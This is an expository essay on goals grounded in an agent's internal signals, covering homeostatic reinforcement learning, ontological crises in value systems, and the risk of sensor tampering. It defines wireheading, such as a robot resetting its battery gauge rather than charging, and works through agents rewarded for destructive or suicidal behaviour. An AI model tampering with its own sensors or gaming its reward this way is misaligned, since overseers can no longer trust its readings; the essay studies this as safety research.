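# Goals Grounded in an Agent's Internal Signals: Stability Under World-Model Change and the Risk of Sensor Tampering

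## What is a goal grounded in an agent's own body?

In the classical account of thirst, the state of an animal's blood triggers its search for water, whatever the animal believes about water or rivers. Some researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics propose giving machines goals of the same type, such as keeping the battery charged, keeping the processor cool and avoiding strain on the joints. These goals are *internally grounded*, meaning that they refer to quantities inside the agent or to its sensor readings of those quantities. Most goals, such as "Deliver the parcel to room 12", refer to states of the outside world. "Keep the charge near 80 per cent" is internally grounded even though a robot usually has to drive somewhere and plug itself in to achieve it.

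An *agent* is any system that takes in observations and chooses actions. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) defines the agent's *environment* as what lies outside the agent, changes in response to its actions, and supplies its observations. Taken literally, this definition leaves out observations that come from inside the agent, and an internally grounded goal depends on those.

Most work on such goals uses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which the agent receives a number, the *reward*, after each step and learns by trial which actions bring the most reward over time. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1. In the usual set-up, the designer chooses the reward freely and treats it as coming from the environment. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term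 nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, object that this set-up gives the agent no body. In their alternative, the agent's body computes the reward from its own internal state.

Many agents also predict using a *world model*, a representation of what exists and how actions change it. The *ontology* of a world model is the set of kinds of things and states it contains. One delivery robot's model might contain rooms, doors and chargers, while another's might contain only a grid of free and occupied cells, with no chargers. The goal "be at charger 3" makes no sense in the second model until someone works out which cells correspond to charger 3, but the goal "keep the charge near 80 per cent" does not seem to need that step.

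An *internal variable* is a real quantity in the agent's body or hardware, such as the charge stored in its battery. An *internal reading* is a sensor's measurement of that quantity. A robot's battery gauge infers the stored charge from quantities such as voltage and current, and it can be wrong. If the actual charge is 50 per cent but the reading is 80, software that relies on the gauge will keep the robot working when it should be going to recharge. The sensing that produces such readings is called *interoception*. The word comes from the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who in 1906, according to *On the Origin of Interoception*, called the internal surface of the body "interoceptive" and the surface in contact with the environment "exteroceptive".

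### From homeostasis to drives

*How should we teach homeostasis?* (Kuang and Naik, 2026) traces the idea of homeostasis to the nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard, who held that a free and independent life requires a stable internal environment. Walter Cannon named the idea *homeostasis* in 1926 and described it fully in a 1932 book. As Kuang and Naik stress, a value such as body temperature keeps fluctuating within limits around a *setpoint*, the value at which the body tends to hold it, and the body spends energy to keep it within those limits. Homeostasis is commonly misread as meaning that the value stays fixed.

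*Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) puts this in terms general enough for machines. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, wanted an objective way to tell a live horse from a dead one. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one has little effect on him, but if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he soon dies. Blood pressure is therefore one of what Ashby called the *essential variables*, those closely tied to survival and to each other. An observer can find them without knowing any physiology, by starting members of the species from many different states and watching what happens. The animal returns to normal after a large change in some variables, but after a large change in an essential variable the deviation grows until the animal has become something else. An animal survives, in Ashby's definition, when its behaviour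 "takes no essential variable outside given limits".

Ashby then used essential variables to judge behaviour. A kitten that meets an open fire for the first time may stalk it, sniff at it or walk into it. An experienced cat sits where its skin gets neither too hot nor too cold, and moves when the fire burns up or dies down. Ashby counted the cat's behaviour as adapted because it keeps skin temperature within limits, and he made this judgement before asking what had changed in the kitten's brain. The criterion does not depend on what the cat takes a fire to be.

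In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that a departure from the body's optimum creates a need, that the need produces a *drive*, and that animals learn to do what reduces the drive. His theory did not explain why animals prepare for a disturbance before any deficit exists, or why they work for things that reduce no drive, such as a light that predicts food. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, argue that drive reduction can explain both if the animal is modeled as a learner that looks ahead instead of a simple reflex. One of their examples is an older experiment in which rats received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the ethanol,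 and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response, because warming in advance kept its temperature closer to the setpoint over the following hours than doing nothing did.

This combination of drives and learning, called *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, underlies most current proposals for machines with bodily goals. *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2023) combines this approach with Ashby's cybernetics in a general framework with three requirements. The internal state must have its own dynamics, separate from those of the outside world; it must be kept relatively stable through active regulation; and it must be the source of the agent's primary reward. In reinforcement learning terms, the framework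 splits the whole system's state into an internal and an external part, allows only limited influence between them, and computes reward from the internal part. Candia-Rivera's more recent proposal adds two layers, one that anticipates threats to the internal state and one that explores to learn about it.

### What counts as internal in a machine

Ashby thought the line between inside and outside was partly arbitrary, even for an animal with a skin. When a mechanic with an artificial arm repairs an engine, the arm can be counted either as part of the man or as part of the machinery he is struggling with. Ashby even counted the tongue as part of the environment of the cerebral cortex, since a child has to learn to chew without biting it. In their review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) likewise advise treating the words "internal" and "external"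 with caution.

*INTERO*, a formal vocabulary for robot interoception that Maimon, Wald and colleagues presented at a workshop in December 2025, tries to define the line between internal and external variables exactly, using a concept from probability theory called a *Markov blanket*. This is a set of boundary variables chosen so that, once their values are known, the variables outside give no further information about the variables inside. For example, the temperatures of a robot's processor and the room are related only through the robot's outer shell. Once the shell's temperature is known, the room's temperature gives no further information about the processor's, so the processor's temperature is internal. The test depends on getting the physics right. If a fan blows room air straight over the processor, it opens a second path, and the boundary has to include that path too.

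Maimon and colleagues list two groups of signals that can pass the test. Physical signals include temperatures, current draw and motor strain, while computational signals include the time a system takes to reach a decision or fetch data. The second group matters for software with no robot attached, because a program still runs on hardware that can heat up, slow down or run short of memory. An internal variable passes the test only if the system also monitors it and can use it to adjust its own operation.

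Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, draws the same contrast between interoceptive signals and passive telemetry. A motor temperature logged for a technician is telemetry, but if the same temperature makes the robot slow down, it begins to function as an interoceptive signal. But Candia-Rivera defines interoception by what a signal does rather than where it comes from, so the list of candidates is wider and includes estimates of uncertainty and statistics of prediction error alongside energy, heat and strain.

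Widening the definition of internal variables to include prediction error is a mistake for anyone who wants a goal that does not depend on the agent's view of the world. Charge, temperature and delay are real quantities in the hardware and count as internal variables in the strict sense. A battery, for example, holds its charge whether or not the robot has a world model. Prediction error does not count, because it is the gap between what the world model predicted and what then happened, so it changes when the model changes. Deadlines are doubtful too. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) uses a motivational signal for navigating agents that adds a term for time pressure to a term for low energy reserves, and only the energy term is plainly about the agent's body.

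### Drive and reward in numbers

Keramati and Gutkin write the internal state as a list of numbers H = (h₁, h₂, …), one for each regulated variable, and the setpoint as a matching list H∗. The drive measures how far apart the two are:

D(H) = ( Σᵢ |h∗ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

In words: take each variable's distance from its setpoint, raise it to the power n, add up the results and take the m-th root. The numbers n and m are free, and they fix how steeply the drive climbs. The reward for a step is the fall in drive:

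r = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

For a robot with one internal variable, its charge, setting n = 4 and m = 2 makes the drive the square of the deficit. At a deficit of 6 units, a gain of 2 reduces the drive from 36 to 16 and gives a reward of 20. At a deficit of 3, the same gain reduces the drive from 9 to 1 and gives a reward of 8. If the charge is already at its setpoint, two more units raise the drive from 0 to 4, and the reward is −4. The robot therefore needs no separate rules to make charging more rewarding when the battery is low or to discourage charging when it is full.

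The reward for meeting one need also depends on the agent's other needs. If the charge deficit is 3 and the robot's temperature is also 6 units off, the two units of charge that gave a reward of 8 now give only about 1.1, because the temperature dominates the drive. Keramati and Gutkin show that one need damps another in this way whenever n is greater than m and m is greater than 1, and they compare it to the way hunger suppresses sexual behaviour in animals. The same choice of n and m makes the agent averse to risk. At a deficit of 6, a certain gain of 2 units gives a reward of 20, while a coin toss between 4 units and nothing gives 16 on average.

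Not every implementation keeps these features. The simulated four-legged animal that Yoshida, Arikawa and their co-workers trained in 2024 had two nutrient levels and a drive equal to the sum of their squared deviations, which is the formula with n = 2 and m = 1. With those values, the two needs add up and neither damps the other. The reward also included small penalties for bad posture and effort, so drive reduction was the main part of the reward but not all of it.

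Rewarding the *fall* in drive is not obviously the same as rewarding a low drive. An agent might, for all the definition says, let its battery run down for the pleasure of recharging it. Keramati and Gutkin's central theorem rules this out: provided the agent discounts the future, whatever behaviour maximises the total of discounted rewards also minimises the total of discounted deviations from the setpoint. The proof takes a few lines. Write D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive at successive steps. The discounted rewards add up to

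(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice, once as a loss and once, a step later and slightly discounted, as a gain. Collecting terms gives

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting drive D₀ is fixed and 1 − γ is positive, so the only way to make the total larger is to make the sum of deviations in the second bracket smaller. (It also follows that the total can never exceed D₀.)

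Without discounting (γ = 1), the second term is zero and the path does not matter. Two routes for the one-variable robot show the effect, both starting at a deficit of 4 and ending at the setpoint three steps later.

| Deficit over time | Total reward, γ = 1 | Total reward, γ = 0.9 | Discounted deviation, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0, 0 | 16 | 15.6 | 4 |
| 4, 6, 2, 0 | 16 | 12.04 | 39.6 |

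The second robot ran its battery lower before charging it. An agent that does not discount has no reason to prefer the first route, since the value of reducing its drive later fully offsets any increase along the way. This would hold even if the detour nearly drained the battery.

Keramati and Gutkin prove the result for paths that end exactly at the setpoint. The algebra also covers an endless run in which the drive stays bounded, because discounting shrinks the last term to zero. The result does not hold exactly for a run that stops short of the setpoint, because the final deviation then carries extra weight. The theorem describes the best behaviour but does not guarantee that a given learning algorithm will find it.

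Candia-Rivera's formula starts from the reward for an external task and subtracts a cost that grows as internal variables leave their preferred ranges, multiplied by a weight λ. If the task reward is zero and the cost equals the drive, this leads to the same objective as Keramati and Gutkin's. If there is a task reward and the weight and cost are finite, a large enough reward outweighs the cost. The subtraction alone therefore cannot prevent success at the task from making up for internal instability, although Candia-Rivera suggests it may. Preventing this requires the hard limits that Candia-Rivera adds elsewhere in the design.

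The theorem is about an agent's internal variables, but a working machine has only readings of them. Keramati and Gutkin assume that the agent observes its internal state in full and leave noisy observation to future work, though in their account of eating, the reward already rests on an estimate of the food's effect on the body, based on taste and smell. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) defines the setpoint as a value of the interoceptive signal itself. The algebra is valid in both cases because it holds for any numbers that go into D. But when those numbers are readings, the theorem guarantees only that the best behaviour keeps the readings near their setpoint, and whether a battery stays charged depends on how accurate its gauge is.

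### Two questions

Such goals might not keep their meaning through an *ontology change*, in which the agent replaces its world model with one that has different states or kinds of things. For example, the robot that mapped rooms and chargers might now map a grid of cells. This is a bigger change than revising probabilities within the same model. Lee and colleagues call internal states a "universal" context because they continue to guide behaviour when the external environment changes. But the environment can change without the agent replacing its world model, so this does not show that goals grounded in internal states would keep their meaning through an ontology change.

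The other question is whether the agent will maintain its body or just its gauge readings. *Sensor tampering* means changing an internal reading without changing the internal variable it should report, as when a robot resets its gauge to 80 per cent but leaves the battery flat. It is one form of *wireheading*, which means satisfying a goal by changing the signal used to measure it instead of what that signal measures.

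## Why would such a goal survive a change of world model?

When an agent replaces its world model, its old goal may no longer refer to anything in the new one. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*. He treats a goal as a *utility function*, which assigns each state in the agent's ontology a number, with higher numbers for better states. A function defined only on the old states assigns no numbers to the new ones, so the agent cannot compare its plans until the new states have values too.

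His example is an agent that is taught classical physics and given the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. A programmer can define that goal in terms of the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its utility still depends on temperature, which still depends on the movement of atoms, but the agent can't look up that movement in a model that has no atoms.

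An agent can face an ontological crisis without discovering new physics. *Ontology identification*, an article on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that an agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent the objects it cares about long before it discovers what they are really made of. The delivery robot does this when it replaces the rooms and chargers in its model with a grid of cells.

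### Translating the old goal

De Blanc works out a repair for simple models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol that depends on the new state. Such a model consists of a table Tˣ for each action x, which gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a table A, which gives the probability of each sensor symbol in each state. He assumes that the agent's body fixes the possible actions and sensor symbols, so the old and new models share them.

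The repair is a translation map, φ, which takes each state of the new ontology to a state of the old one, or to a spread of probabilities over several old states. This direction can look backwards, but the old utility function U accepts only old states, so the agent has to convert a new state into old terms before it can score it. The composed function U∘φ does both steps. The utility of a new state s is the average of the old utilities, weighted by how strongly φ links s to each old state t:

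(U∘φ)(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) · U(t)

Many maps would produce a utility function, so the method needs a way to choose a good map. De Blanc wants the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have nearly identical structures, the map should be nearly a perfect one-to-one match. He reasons that both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble it and therefore each other.

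To measure how close a map comes to this, he adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. It need not be a true inverse. With both maps, the agent can use either model to simulate the other. It starts from a new state, translates it into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back. If the maps are good, the answer is close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also agree, after translation, about what the sensors will show. He therefore chooses φ and φ⁻¹ together to minimise

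Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. It is zero for a perfect match and infinite if the approximation rules out something that can in fact happen.

The test case is an agent in a corridor that it thinks has four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. A simple search for a mapping φ from the new model to the old one, run ten times from random starting points, found several different solutions. The best one maps the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, and new squares 2 and 4 to old squares 2 and 3. The new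 middle square has no natural counterpart, and φ splits it almost evenly between old squares 2 and 3.

The composed utility is 1 for the right-hand square and 0 for the others, as most people would expect. If the old goal had been to stand on the third of the four squares, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the fourth of the five squares and about 0.5 to the middle one.

Even here the match is imperfect. If the agent moves right from the new middle square, it lands on square 4. Predicting the same move through the old model gives square 4 a probability of only about 0.36 and the right end about 0.50. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally impractical for large ontologies.

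### The argument for readings

A goal defined over sensor readings would need no translation. The argument has three premises:

1. The agent's body fixes the set of readings that its sensors can produce.
2. Every world model that the agent might adopt predicts those readings, given the agent's actions.
3. The goal is a function of sequences of readings and of nothing else.

It follows that the goal has a value under every world model. If h stands for a complete sequence of readings, the expected utility of a plan π under a model M is

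V(π, M) = Σₕ P(h | π, M) · U(h)

The model appears only in the probability P, so changing the model changes the agent's predictions but not its utility function U. But in the translated version, the utility function contains φ, which someone has to rebuild for each new model.

De Blanc describes this solution for sensor inputs in general. He notes that the set of possible input sequences is one part of an agent's ontology that does not change, and he gives AIXI as an example of an agent built on this principle. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, and according to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, its states are complete histories of its interaction with that environment.

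He then rejects the idea because people who build agents care about how those agents change the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. He would rather write the desired changes into the utility function than rely on an outside signal that the agent may try to manipulate.

This objection is strong against a robot that is supposed to deliver parcels and receives a reward signal for doing so. It is weaker against a robot that is supposed to keep itself charged, because the builder's aim concerns the robot's own battery rather than a distant change. The objection still applies, though, because the battery gauge is a proxy for the charge.

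Such a goal survives a change of world model because it is defined over what the agent can observe. The readings don't have to be internal, and a goal defined over camera images would be just as stable. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) starts in a similar way from preferences over histories, and treats goals as coming before any account of how the environment works. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* goes further and defines rewards over the observable consequences of everything the agent could do, so they exist in every ontology even when the agent does not currently perceive them. Internal sensing has the separate benefit of measuring something close to what the builder wants.

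### A charger in the corridor

De Blanc's corridor has no charger, but suppose we add one. The old model has four squares, with the charger at the right end. The designer wants the robot to stay charged, so she gives it the goal of standing at the right end. The new model has five squares, with the charger on the fourth.

Let the robot stay still as well as move, and give it a battery gauge with a setpoint of 8. A step that ends on the charger's square raises the reading by 2, up to a limit of 8. Any other step lowers it by 1. The robot starts on the leftmost square with a reading of 6. A charge goal can score a plan by adding up the distances between the readings and 8, with a low total being good. Here are two plans over six steps:

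| Plan | Readings predicted by old model | Readings predicted by new model | Total distance from 8, old model | Total distance from 8, new model | Steps at right end, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep moving right | 5, 4, 6, 8, 8, 8 | 5, 4, 6, 5, 4, 3 | 9 | 21 | 3 |
| Three steps right, then stay | 5, 4, 6, 8, 8, 8 | 5, 4, 6, 8, 8, 8 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Under the old model, the two plans are equally good for either goal. Under the new model, the translated goal favours the plan that keeps moving right, because the other plan stops one square short of the right end. A robot that follows this plan passes over the charger, stops beside it and runs out of power at the ninth step. The charge goal favours stopping on the fourth square, where the charger is, and doesn't require anyone to specify what "right end" means in a longer corridor.

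De Blanc considers standing one step short of the right end as a possible answer to his original puzzle, but thinks it stretches plausibility. With the charger in place, that answer is correct, but no translation map could reach it from what the robot sees of the corridor's ends.

So far, the translation map has had to match only what the robot sees. Suppose it also has to match a signal for whether the battery is charging. In the old model, the robot always charges when it sees the right end. In the new model, it sees the right end without charging, a combination that no old square can produce. The divergence is therefore infinite for every possible φ, and the criterion cannot choose between them. Allowing each sensor a small chance of error makes the divergence finite, but the result then depends on which sensor is more reliable in the old model. If vision is more reliable, the old right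 end tends to match the new right end, and if the charging signal is more reliable, it tends to match the charger. A designer who knew in advance that charging was the purpose could set this up correctly, but could also have written the goal in terms of charge.

### What carries over

In the table, the readings 5, 4, 6, 8, 8, 8 score 9 under both models. The charge goal still has a value after the change, and it still ranks any two sequences of readings in the same order. But the ranking of the robot's plans changes. "Keep moving right" was as good as any plan before the change and is a bad one afterwards.

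*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) defines a goal as a preference ordering over distributions of experience, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. Distributions that the goal ranks as equal form a class called a telic state. If someone only wants to reach the park, every route there belongs to the same class. If they also want coffee on the way, the routes that pass the café form a separate class. The paper assumes a fixed model of the environment, so the agent's behaviour alone determines which class it ends up in. If the model changes and the goal does not, the classes stay the same and behaviours move between them, as "keep moving right" does in the corridor.

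Subgoals are as vulnerable to change as plans are. If a robot learned to head for the right end whenever its battery was low, and the charger has since moved, that subgoal now leads it past the charger.

The same is true of learned values. Most reinforcement learning agents store an estimate of how much future reward each state leads to, and these estimates apply only to the states of a particular model. The old robot has a high estimate for the last of four squares, but the new model has five squares and no estimates for any of them.

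A translation map φ could still supply first guesses for the new estimates, and the robot could correct the wrong ones. If φ wrongly gives the right end a high estimated value, the robot goes there, its gauge falls, and ordinary learning lowers the estimate. But if φ wrongly makes the right end the *goal*, the robot achieves its goal by going there, and no later reading can count as evidence against it. An internally grounded goal therefore gives the agent a fixed standard for correcting everything else it has to relearn. The agent still has to do that relearning, and a robot with little charge left may run out before it finishes.

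### How secure are the premises?

The premise that an agent's body fixes which readings are possible comes from picturing the agent as separate from its environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates that picture with Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and a controller and stands entirely outside the game. AIXI resembles Alexei. Emmy, who is playing real life, is part of the world she acts on, is made of the same materials, and has no well-defined input and output channels. A robot is like Emmy in that its gauge is one more piece of hardware in the world, so the set of possible readings stays fixed only as long as nobody replaces the gauge or rebuilds the body around it.

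Some models predict the readings only up to a point, so the premise that every model predicts them can fail. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to utility functions over histories and have to deal with hypotheses that predict a finite stretch of history and then nothing. A utility function over endless histories is undefined for a history that stops. The designer has to add a rule for valuing such histories, and the readings do not determine which rule to use.

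One rule treats the stop as the agent's death and counts only the rewards up to that moment. Another treats it as ignorance and assumes the worst possible continuation. The choice of rule can reverse the agent's decision. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, the agent can take a safe reward of 1 at each step, or try for a reward of 2 with a one-half chance that everything ends before it arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1 in total. Always taking the risk is worth 2/3 if a stop means death. Under the worst-continuation rule it is worth 4/3, because the lowest reward in this example is 1 and the agent counts that amount for every step after a stop.

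For a robot with a battery this is a practical matter, because a flat battery ends the readings. Suppose the robot's reward at each step is minus its distance from the setpoint. If rewards stop when the battery runs flat, a robot that cannot reach a charger gets a higher total reward by running flat sooner. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work by Martin, Everitt and Hutter on such suicidal behaviour in agents with negative rewards.

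Keramati and Gutkin's reward, the *fall* in drive, avoids this. A robot whose battery runs flat stops receiving rewards, just as it would if its drive never changed again, so running flat counts as staying at its last deviation forever. Homeostatic reinforcement learning therefore has a sensible rule for death built in, at least when an empty battery is the worst state the drive can register.

The most restrictive premise is that the goal concerns only readings. "Keep the gauge reading near 8" satisfies it, but "keep the battery charged" does not, because it concerns the charge itself. A new model may describe charge in different terms, as quantum physics does with temperature. A goal about an internal *variable* can therefore lead to an ontological crisis even though the variable is inside the robot.

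Such a goal may survive for other reasons. *Embedded Agency* observes that people value things like tables, chairs and other people, which exist only in high-level models, so they keep their values when their model of physics changes. The paper leaves open what happens when the high-level model changes. A temperature goal stated in terms of thermometers would have survived de Blanc's quantum revolution more easily than one stated in terms of atoms.

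*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when such a concept is guaranteed to carry over. Suppose two models make the same predictions about two observations, and in each model a hidden quantity accounts for the whole connection between the observations. The old model's hidden quantity is guaranteed to be a function of the new model's, whatever the new one is, if and only if each observation alone is enough to determine the old quantity. Temperature nearly meets this condition. Any fair-sized portion of a gas at equilibrium gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one portion reveal almost nothing about another portion some distance away.

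The function in this theorem maps the new model to the old one, so it can serve as φ. If the quantum model makes the same predictions about the portions of gas and explains how they are connected, de Blanc's agent can recover its temperature goal. The same reasoning could protect a goal about the temperature of a robot's own processor. But the guarantee holds only if both models predict the same observations, and an agent often changes its model because the old one predicted them wrongly. For example, the two models of the corridor differ on where the battery charges, and a charging robot needs to know this.

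### Can an agent avoid the crisis by never changing its ontology?

One could argue that the crisis should never arise. A Bayesian agent begins with a *prior*, a set of hypotheses with a probability for each, and learns by shifting probability among them. If the designer defines the prior and the utility function over the same ontology, every state the agent could come to believe in already has a utility, however surprising the evidence. De Blanc's practical proposal is similar. He suggests giving the agent a probability distribution over many ontologies and translating the goal into all of them before switching the agent on.

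The argument is right that the utility function stays defined, but that may not be enough. *Ontology identification* shows why with an imaginary agent, AIXI-atomic, that wants to make as much diamond as possible. All its hypotheses are worlds of classical atoms, and its utility function counts carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, it cannot conclude that the world is quantum, because it has no such hypothesis. Its simplest remaining explanation is an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to its webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined world outside that computer. It avoids a crisis but no longer pursues the diamonds its designers meant.

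A robot restricted to four-square corridors would do something similar on a smaller scale. It might explain the extra step to the far end by supposing that its wheels sometimes slip.

The argument applies to a goal defined over readings without this drawback. The agent's prior and utility function share only the set of readings, so its hypotheses can contain atoms, quantum fields or five-square corridors as long as they predict those readings. AIXI works this way. As *ontology identification* points out, we have no general method for finding diamonds inside an arbitrary program that predicts AIXI's inputs, although we can read the predicted inputs.

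The argument also assumes an agent large enough to start with every hypothesis it will ever need. *Embedded Agency* argues that an agent inside the world is smaller than the world, so its prior does not contain the true hypothesis. According to the paper, such an agent has to learn in ways that ordinary Bayesian updating does not cover. Real robots will sometimes need states they did not start with.

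Under a rule from decision theory that goes back to Karni and Vierø, the relative probabilities of old possibilities stay the same when an agent becomes aware of new ones. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) generalises the rule to cases where the agent also learns that some old possibilities are false. Suppose a robot thinks its charger is twice as likely to be on square 4 as on square 3, and then learns that there is a square 5. Both probabilities may fall to make room for it, but square 4 stays twice as likely as square 3. The rule covers only probabilities, so if the robot's goal is to stand on a particular square, someone still has to decide what square 5 is worth. If it has a charge goal, the value of square 5 follows from how likely the gauge is to rise there.

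## Can an internal signal stay the same and lose its meaning?

Suppose a computer adjusts its fan and workload to hold its processor at 70 degrees Celsius. After some change to the machine, "the goal has kept its meaning" could mean three things. It could mean that the goal is still defined, so the agent can use it to score any plan. It could mean that the reading still tracks the same internal variable, so a reading of 70 still goes with a processor at 70 degrees. Or it could mean that holding the processor at 70 degrees still serves the purpose for which someone chose that goal, which is to get as much work as possible out of the processor without damaging it.

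The invariance argument is that a goal defined over readings has a value under every world model. This shows only that the goal is still defined, which would also be true if the thermometer came loose and measured the air in the case, or if the designer had picked the wrong setpoint.

### When the hardware changes

Suppose a technician replaces the processor with chips that suffer damage above 60 degrees. The thermometer stays in place and remains accurate, the agent's world model doesn't have to change, and the goal is still defined. But holding the processor at 70 degrees now damages it.

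Under the squared-deviation drive from the battery example, the agent's drive is 15² = 225 at a safe 55 degrees. If the agent lets the chips warm to 70, the drive falls to zero and the agent receives a reward of 225. A more capable learner does more harm because it holds the damaging temperature more steadily. Even destroying the chips brings no penalty when the reward is based on the fall in drive. An agent whose readings stop keeps its last deviation, and if a chip burns out at exactly 70 degrees, that deviation is zero, the best possible value.

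The agent's world model may correctly predict that the chips will burn out, but that prediction doesn't affect a drive that depends only on temperature.

If the technician replaces the thermometer instead, the reading may stop tracking the variable. If the new one reports in Fahrenheit, software that still aims for 70 will try to hold the processor at about 21 degrees Celsius, and will cut its workload to almost nothing. The problem is subtler with batteries. At 3.3 volts an ordinary lithium-ion cell is almost empty, but a lithium iron phosphate cell can be more than half full, so a gauge designed for one type shows the wrong charge for the other. De Blanc lists replaced sensors among the problems he leaves to others.

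Hardware also changes when nobody touches it. When a battery that has lost a third of its capacity is 80 per cent full, it holds only about 53 per cent of the energy in a full new one. The gauge may still show the charge level accurately, but the robot can no longer work as long on that charge.

### Whose charge counts?

An agent's body is one of the objects in its world model. According to *Minimal self-models and the free energy principle*, the body differs from the other objects because it constantly supplies a "background buzz" of bodily sensation. An agent that replaces its ontology may therefore also revise its view of which object, or objects, it is, and the goal "keep my charge near 80 per cent" depends on that view.

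For example, someone copies a robot's software into a second robot, and both are at 50 per cent charge. A power pack can add a total of 30 percentage points, either to one robot or split between them. The table shows the drive, measured as the squared deviation from 80, under four rules for whose charge counts. A lower drive is better.

| What the copy counts | Each robot takes 15 | This copy takes all 30 |
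|---|---|---|
| Only its own charge | 225 | 0 |
| Both robots, squared deviations added | 450 | 900 |
| The average charge of the two | 225 | 225 |
| The better-charged robot | 225 | 0 |

A copy that counts only its own charge takes the whole pack, one that adds the deviations shares it, and one that uses the average has no preference. A copy that counts only the better-charged robot wants one robot to get the whole pack but doesn't care which. The original robot's goal fit all four rules, because they agree when there is only one body. No gauge reading can be used to determine which rule is the right continuation of that goal.

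A programmer can avoid the question by tying the drive to one input channel, so that each copy regulates the reading of whichever gauge is plugged into that channel. This works less well for an agent running on several machines, with several gauges. If it regulates their average, a reading of 80 per cent could come from eight full batteries and two flat ones.

Tools raise the same issue as the artificial arm of Ashby's mechanic. Lee and colleagues define internal states by their function, not by their location inside a biological body, so a power drill whose battery gauge feeds into the robot's control system could count as part of the robot. If the drill's charge is 20 per cent, its setpoint is 80, and the drive is a sum of squared deviations, connecting the drill raises the drive by 3,600. Disconnecting it lowers the drive by the same amount, so the robot is rewarded for disconnecting a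 drill that needs charging. It would also be rewarded for no longer counting an overheating arm as its own. A designer can remove this incentive by giving no reward for changes in the robot's boundary, but then someone has to specify where that boundary is.

In animals, the body mostly fixes what an internal signal means. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, contrasts ordinary digital software with "mortal" computation, in which the software dies with its hardware. A mortal agent can't copy itself to another machine, so only one body's needs could be its own. Kiefer thinks that genuine motivation requires this type of hardware, but doubts that the essence of agency is self-preservation above all else, at least on a narrow notion of "self". If that is right, tying a program to one body determines which internal signal it has, but not how much that signal should matter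 to it.

### When the reading is already an inference

The invariance argument also assumes that the drive depends only on readings. A prominent account of interoception implies that this is false of animals. According to *Breathlessness and the brain*, the brain has no direct access to any stimulus, inside or outside the body. In *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, Seth and Friston (2016) describe bodily states as hidden causes that the brain has to infer, using a generative model that predicts the sensory signals each possible cause would produce. In their account, this model covers the body and the outside world together.

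A robot built this way could have the same reading before and after an ontology change and yet have a different drive. Suppose it combines its gauge reading with a prediction from its world model:

estimated charge = w × reading + (1 − w) × prediction

The weight w, between 0 and 1, reflects how much the robot trusts the gauge relative to the prediction. The robot has parked where its world model places a charger, so the model predicts a charge of 80, but the gauge reads 50. With w = 0.5, the estimate is 65, and with a setpoint of 80, the drive is (80 − 65)² = 225. The robot then adopts a new world model in which that spot has no charger, and the prediction falls to 50. The estimate falls to 50 and the drive rises to 900, although the gauge has read 50 throughout.

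The invariance argument holds only when the weight w = 1. In Seth and Friston's terms, w depends on *precision*, a measure of a signal's reliability that the brain also has to infer.

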